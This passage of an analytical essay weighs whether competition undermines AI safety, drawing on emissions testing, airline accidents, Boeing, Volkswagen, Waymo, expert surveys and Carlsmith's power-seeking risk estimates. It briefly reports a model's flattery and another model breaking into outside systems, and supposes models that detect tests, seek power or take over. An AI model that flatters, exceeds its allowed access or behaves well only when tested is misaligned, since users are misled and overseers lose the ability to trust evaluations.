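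A car's chance of passing was 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional rival within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks), after the researchers adjusted for the car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so each additional rival corresponded to slightly more than 1% fewer failures.

Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. This suggests that leniency in crowded areas was not simply due to mechanics learning tricks from their neighbours. Nearby rivals also made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners seldom shop around.

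New stations responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones did. Most new stations closed within two years, so they badly needed customers. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which weaker teams take more risks.

Bennett and colleagues also compared cars that were easy and hard to pass dishonestly. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes, but its computer then lists some self-checks as incomplete until someone drives it for a while. Cars built from 1996 to 2000 could pass with two incomplete checks, and newer ones with only one. Each rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Newer cars fail less often, which may explain part of the difference, but the result suggests that a test that is harder to cheat can remove much of the effect of competition.

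Competition was also only a small part of the problem, and even a station without close rivals had reasons to please its customers. The average station had 1.6 rivals within 0.2 miles, which led it to pass about 2% of the cars that would otherwise have failed. Studies of older, easily manipulated tests had estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed.

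The same problem could affect AI audits. If developers can choose among several auditors, a strict one may lose business to a lenient one. Companies that issue bonds pay to have them rated, and Bennett and colleagues cite a study in which ratings rose when a third rating agency entered the market.

### Airline profits and accidents

Competition might also reduce safety by leaving companies with less money for maintenance and training. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident records of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their profits in the previous year. She used a Poisson model, a standard method for counts of rare events, and controlled for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, and foreign and Alaskan routes.

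An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, for example 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect was larger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, so the link is probably not fully explained by some managers being good at both making money and preventing accidents. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines, and there was no clear effect among the largest.

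Rose measured profits, not the number of rivals, and profits can fall because of a recession or expensive fuel as well as competition. A more direct test came after 1978, when the US government stopped controlling fares and routes. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* quotes a lawyer, Paul Stephen Dempsey, who argued in 1990 that the resulting price competition had harmed safety. Rose found no rise in accident risk after deregulation. In one version of her model, the accident rate fell by about 7% a year over the whole period, so one year of ordinary progress brought about the same reduction as that associated with the 7.6 points of margin.

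The economist Evans obtained almost the same estimate as Rose from 105 airlines. But a later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident.

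Rose could not have found this pattern with a model in which extra profit always moves the accident rate in the same direction. If the later study is right, managers may be most tempted to cut safety spending when a small cut would let them reach a target. An AI company slightly short of its sales goal might then be more worrying than one far behind.

### Boeing and Volkswagen

Boeing developed the 737 MAX because Airbus was winning orders with its fuel-efficient A320neo. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in its final 2020 report that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor, and left it out of the pilots' manual. It had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training,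 which gave Boeing a reason to play down the changes.

The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. After the first, in October 2018, the US aviation regulator estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The regulator reminded pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months later. Regulators then grounded the aircraft, and the US grounding lasted 20 months.

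Airlines and passengers wanted a safe aircraft, but they couldn't demand a fix for software they didn't know about. Volkswagen's customers had less reason to object, because other people breathed most of the pollution. The company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, admitting that its engineers had realised they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet American emissions limits and sell well there. They wrote software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

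Volkswagen sold such cars in America for about six years. University researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Like Ofria's digital organisms, the cars behaved well only under test conditions, but Volkswagen's engineers had designed them to do so. The company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US penalties, and more in other settlements.

Both cases are famous because they went wrong, and many other manufacturers faced strong competition in the same years without comparable scandals.

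### Industries that became safer while competing

Commercial aviation has the best long-run safety record. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres calculated that a passenger's risk of dying fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Competition may not have caused this improvement, because aircraft and air traffic control got better, investigators published the causes of crashes, and regulators held every airline to the same minimum standards.

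Driverless taxis are a more recent example. In September, Waymo (2026), which has the same parent company as Google, published an analysis of its safety record up to June 2026. Across 271 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo bases its count on crash reports that US regulators require, and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

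Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar conclusion in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which covered 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Austin was an exception to the overall pattern, according to Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*.

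On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways and called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered a closed construction zone six days earlier. Another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents had interrupted the freeway service in May, and Waymo's corrections had not solved the problem. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

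The ban is consistent with the 82% figure, because Waymo's estimate for human drivers leaves out freeways. A good safety record in one setting may therefore be weak evidence of safety in another. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo also keeps changing its software, so miles driven with older versions are an imperfect guide to the safety of its current cars. AI developers replace their models even faster.

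Waymo has rivals, but its rich parent company has supported it since it began as a Google project in 2009. Few start-ups could wait that long for revenue. A former rival, General Motors' Cruise, lost its California permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Regulators said Cruise had withheld part of what happened. The accident and this lack of candour led to Cruise's exit from the market the following year, when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis.

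### When competition and safety go together

The industries differ in what customers and regulators can find out and do.

| | Airlines | Driverless taxis | Emissions-testing stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of harm | Crashes are hard to hide | Companies must report even minor crashes | Nobody notices the extra pollution from one car |
| What customers want | A safe flight | A safe ride | A pass, often whatever the car emits |
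| Power to stop operations | Regulators can ground aircraft | Regulators can suspend permits | The state can revoke licences |
| Comparison of records | Accidents per flight | Crashes per mile | Requires detailed statistics on many cars |

Regulators' power to stop a company wasn't enough by itself. New York audited every station at least once in 2010, but suspended or revoked the licences of fewer than 2% of them. Regulators could have grounded the 737 MAX after its first crash, but didn't. They also need evidence, and they have to use their power before they are certain.

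AI releases meet these conditions only in part. ChatGPT's exaggerated flattery was visible within days, but Anthropic took about seven months to discover that one of its models had broken into outside systems. Some faults also please customers, as a lenient emissions test pleases car owners. A model that recognises tests could behave better during them than in real use, as Volkswagen's cars did, even if nobody planned it. Monitoring models in real use, including inside the companies that build them, would be the equivalent of measuring cars' emissions on the road.

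In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, which showed that it can stop a release. But it cannot recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. A hospital or bank that has built its work around one model may also have no substitute ready if it is withdrawn, whereas airlines could fly other aircraft while the 737 MAX was grounded.

Comparing AI developers' safety records is harder still. Buyers have no figure like injury crashes per million miles, because models do many different jobs and a serious fault may never be discovered. Tests can rank models, but the results may depend on the test. For example, Claude Mythos 5.1 looked far safer in AISI's simulations than in one of Anthropic's. Insurers might demand better records before selling cover, but they are already pulling back from covering AI risks. Neither insurance nor lawsuits could compensate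 anyone after human extinction.

### Learning from accidents

All these industries could also survive their accidents. After a plane crash, investigators studied the wreckage while thousands of other aircraft kept flying, and engineers changed the next design. No industry offers a precedent for a first accident that people cannot recover from, and if one had caused such an accident, nobody would have been able to learn from it.

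People also measure safety by counting accidents. Waymo's 82% figure rests on about 180 injury crashes, which are enough to estimate a rate. An existential catastrophe has never happened, but that is weak evidence that the risk is low. ChatGPT has been on the market for four years. If the risk had been constant and there were no other evidence, four years without a catastrophe would rule out only an annual risk above about 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The real risk could be far smaller, but four years is too short a period to show that.

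Near misses may partly fill the gap. In the 1980s, the airlines Rose studied had 87 reported hazardous incidents but only three accidents per million departures. Because incidents were so much more common, six years of data were enough for her to detect a clear link between profits and safety among small and medium-sized airlines. Among the smallest, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer incidents.

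Among the largest airlines, however, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. Rose warns that careful airlines may report a larger share of their incidents, which would make them look more dangerous than careless ones. AI developers that disclose their models' misbehaviour face the same problem, unless every developer must follow the same reporting rules. Even complete reports would not reveal the danger of a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

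## What surveyed experts and forecasters estimate

Researchers can't measure the risk of an existential catastrophe from accident records, so they have asked experts to estimate it. Few surveys cover competition between AI developers. The main exception is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), in which 272 experts compared 24 risks from AI.

### How a panel of experts rated competition

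The researchers used the Delphi method, asking the same experts the same questions in three rounds. In September 2025, the experts gave ratings and could explain them. In October and November, they saw how the rest of the group had answered, read anonymous comments, and could change their own ratings. This process lets people correct misunderstandings and judge arguments without knowing who made them. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

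For each risk they said they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause in the five years to September 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Sixty-eight experts rated "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race each other and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

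| Risk | Severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Competition is tied for the highest severity score, but the experts thought three other risks were more likely to end in catastrophe. This ranking is uncertain, because the 16.6% estimate has a margin of error from 12% to 21.6%.

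The experts lowered their estimate for competition by more than half when they assumed practical precautions, compared with a little over 40% for dangerous capabilities and for weapons. They may have thought that slowing a race was easier than containing a dangerous capability. But Saeri and colleagues described the precautions only as "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", so one expert may have imagined voluntary audits and another a binding limit on the pace of AI development.

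The study prints five comments about competition. One expert expected companies to release models even when they knew serious harm was likely, as car and chemical companies have done. Another thought developers could easily reduce the competitive pressure by forming a jointly owned insurer and policing each other through it, since none of them wants to cause AI's equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. In the only comment that explains a changed score, an expert decided after reading the others' comments that competition lay behind many severe harms, because it leads companies to cut corners, deploy too soon and perhaps rush into AI that improves itself. This expert may have changed their mind as much about which category these harms belong in as about how likely they are.

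Every expert also picked the three risks that worried them most, and competition was not among the five risks picked most often. The 68 who rated its severity had claimed expertise in it, so they may worry about it more than the other experts do.

A "catastrophe" in this study can also be much smaller than an existential one. It needs to cause only more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The wave of hacking that Amodei fears, with hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, would qualify even if the world recovered within a year. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, one of which required 800 million deaths. Estimates for 2030 in those tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

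### How researchers divided the risk among scenarios

An older survey, published in 2021, asked about both of Christiano's routes. In August 2020 its organisers wrote to 135 researchers who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied (56%). Each respondent assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then gave a probability to each of these explanations:

- A single hostile AI system quickly took over the world.
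- Many influence-seeking systems failed people at once, as in the sudden route.
- AI systems pursued goals that were easy to measure instead of what people cared about, as in the gradual route.
- Advances in AI made a war between humans much worse.
- Somebody deliberately misused AI.
- Something else happened.

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "something else" was 20%. Despite the similar medians for the named scenarios, individuals disagreed sharply. For every scenario, at least one person gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of them. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

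These numbers are shares of the total risk from AI, so they don't show how likely a catastrophe is. If two people both give the gradual route 10%, but one puts the total risk at 5% and the other at 50%, their estimates of a catastrophe by that route are 0.5% and 5%. The survey also didn't ask about competition.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest because its respondents answered more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Nobody seems to have repeated the question. A large survey by AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers about the total risk instead, and the median respondent put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at about 5–10%.

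### Multiplying Carlsmith's six conditions

In 2021, Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of his six conditions for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, then multiplied the estimates. Each probability in the table assumes that the conditions above it hold. The last column gives the median answers of a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, who considered the same conditions in 2023.

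| Condition | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's running total | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands what power would do for them, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than systems that would not | 40% | 21% | 58% |
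| Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith's total is a product of probabilities, so halving any one of them, such as lowering the probability of strong incentives to deploy from 80% to 40%, would halve the total to about 2.6%.

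This calculation doesn't measure the effect of competition. Carlsmith expected strong incentives to build such systems mainly because they would be useful, and they would be useful to a monopoly too. Competition probably matters more to whether developers release misaligned systems and whether people can regain control afterwards. If a rule for all developers reduced the probabilities of enormous damage and of permanent loss of power by a quarter each, to 49% and 30%, Carlsmith's total would fall from 5.1% to 2.9%.

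Carlsmith warns that the method has biases. People may forget to assume that the earlier conditions hold when they estimate a later one, and they are often reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% can reach a total of at most 53% with six steps, but 81% with two. A catastrophe could also happen without all six conditions, for instance if somebody built such a system out of curiosity. His total covers only AI that seeks power, so it leaves out much of the gradual route.

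Joseph Carlsmith called his 2021 estimate of about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Small changes in the probabilities he assigned to each condition can shift the total this much. It would have doubled if he had assigned 57% instead of 40% to each of the two conditions he thought least likely.

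### Where the reviewers disagreed with him

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave overall estimates ranging from 0.00002% (one in five million) to more than 77%. Half of the estimates were 2% or lower.

The reviewers disagreed least about incentives. Most accepted that developers would want to deploy power-seeking systems, and of the eleven who gave a separate probability for this condition, ten put it between 50% and 90%. They disagreed more about whether people could recover if such systems did enormous damage. Their estimates of the chance that humanity would then permanently lose power ranged from well under 1% to 95%.

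The superforecasters' answers were similar. They thought strong incentives and difficult alignment were more likely than Carlsmith did, but their overall estimate was 1%, compared with his 5%. They expected people to prevent most of the damage and contain nearly all of the rest. They were also less sure than Carlsmith that a permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe, which is partly an ethical question that a good forecasting record does little to answer. Replacing their median for that condition with Carlsmith's 95% would raise the product of their medians from 0.2% to 0.5%.

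That product is well below the 1% they gave for the whole argument. Medians of separate answers don't have to multiply to the median of the total, but some forecasters may also give a higher number when they estimate the conclusion directly. Daniel Kokotajlo, the second most pessimistic reviewer, gave six probabilities that multiply to about 44% and an overall estimate of 65%. He and other reviewers worried that splitting an argument into many steps makes its conclusion look too unlikely.

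The lowest estimate came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave a 0.1% chance that alignment would be as difficult as Carlsmith's third condition requires. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), he argues that the case for power-seeking AI depends on a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that almost any aim gives an agent a reason to seek power. He examines the leading defences of the thesis and concludes that none establishes a version that strong. If Thorstad is right, the case for the sudden route is much weaker, but the case for the gradual route is less affected, because a system can discourage people from reporting burglaries without seeking power over them.

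The superforecasters' lower estimates made Carlsmith somewhat more sceptical of his own view, since they had considered his argument in some depth. But he did not move far towards their estimates. He found their written arguments mostly unpersuasive, and he noted that their track record is less proven on questions about the distant future.

### How well forecasters have predicted AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress are much easier to check than forecasts of extinction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compares predictions with 18 months of results. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that only company leaders mostly overestimated it, though slightly.

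The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. By November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd also underestimated this, giving it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that figure by July.

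Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Forecasts for several other tests were also close, with the exception of Cybench, a test of hacking skill, for which the median was 20 points too low. According to Todd, most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output.

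Faster-than-expected AI progress is not by itself a reason to raise every estimate of catastrophe. Carlsmith's first two conditions could be treated as already met, since companies are selling AI agents that make plans and AI now outperforms the best humans at some important tasks. If they are, and his other numbers stay the same, his total rises from 5.1% to 9.9%. The product of the superforecasters' medians rises only from 0.2% to 0.3%, because their optimism comes from the later conditions. Faster progress could also make those conditions more likely by leaving less time to fix faults, but the forecasting record doesn't show by how much.

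### Why the estimates are hard to check

People who have chosen to study AI risk are more likely than others to think it is large. Carlsmith says this of himself and of the friends and colleagues he discusses it with. Saeri and colleagues recruited partly through a public form where experts could nominate themselves, and they note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Superforecasters have less reason to exaggerate the danger, but many of them know less about AI. If respondents have all read the same few essays, their similar answers are not independent evidence.

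Reaching 2070 without a catastrophe would also do little to show which estimate was better. The superforecasters gave that outcome a 99% chance and Carlsmith gave it 95%, so it would favour their estimate over his by a ratio of only 99 to 95. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence against the superforecasters' estimate, but it might leave no survivors to use that evidence.
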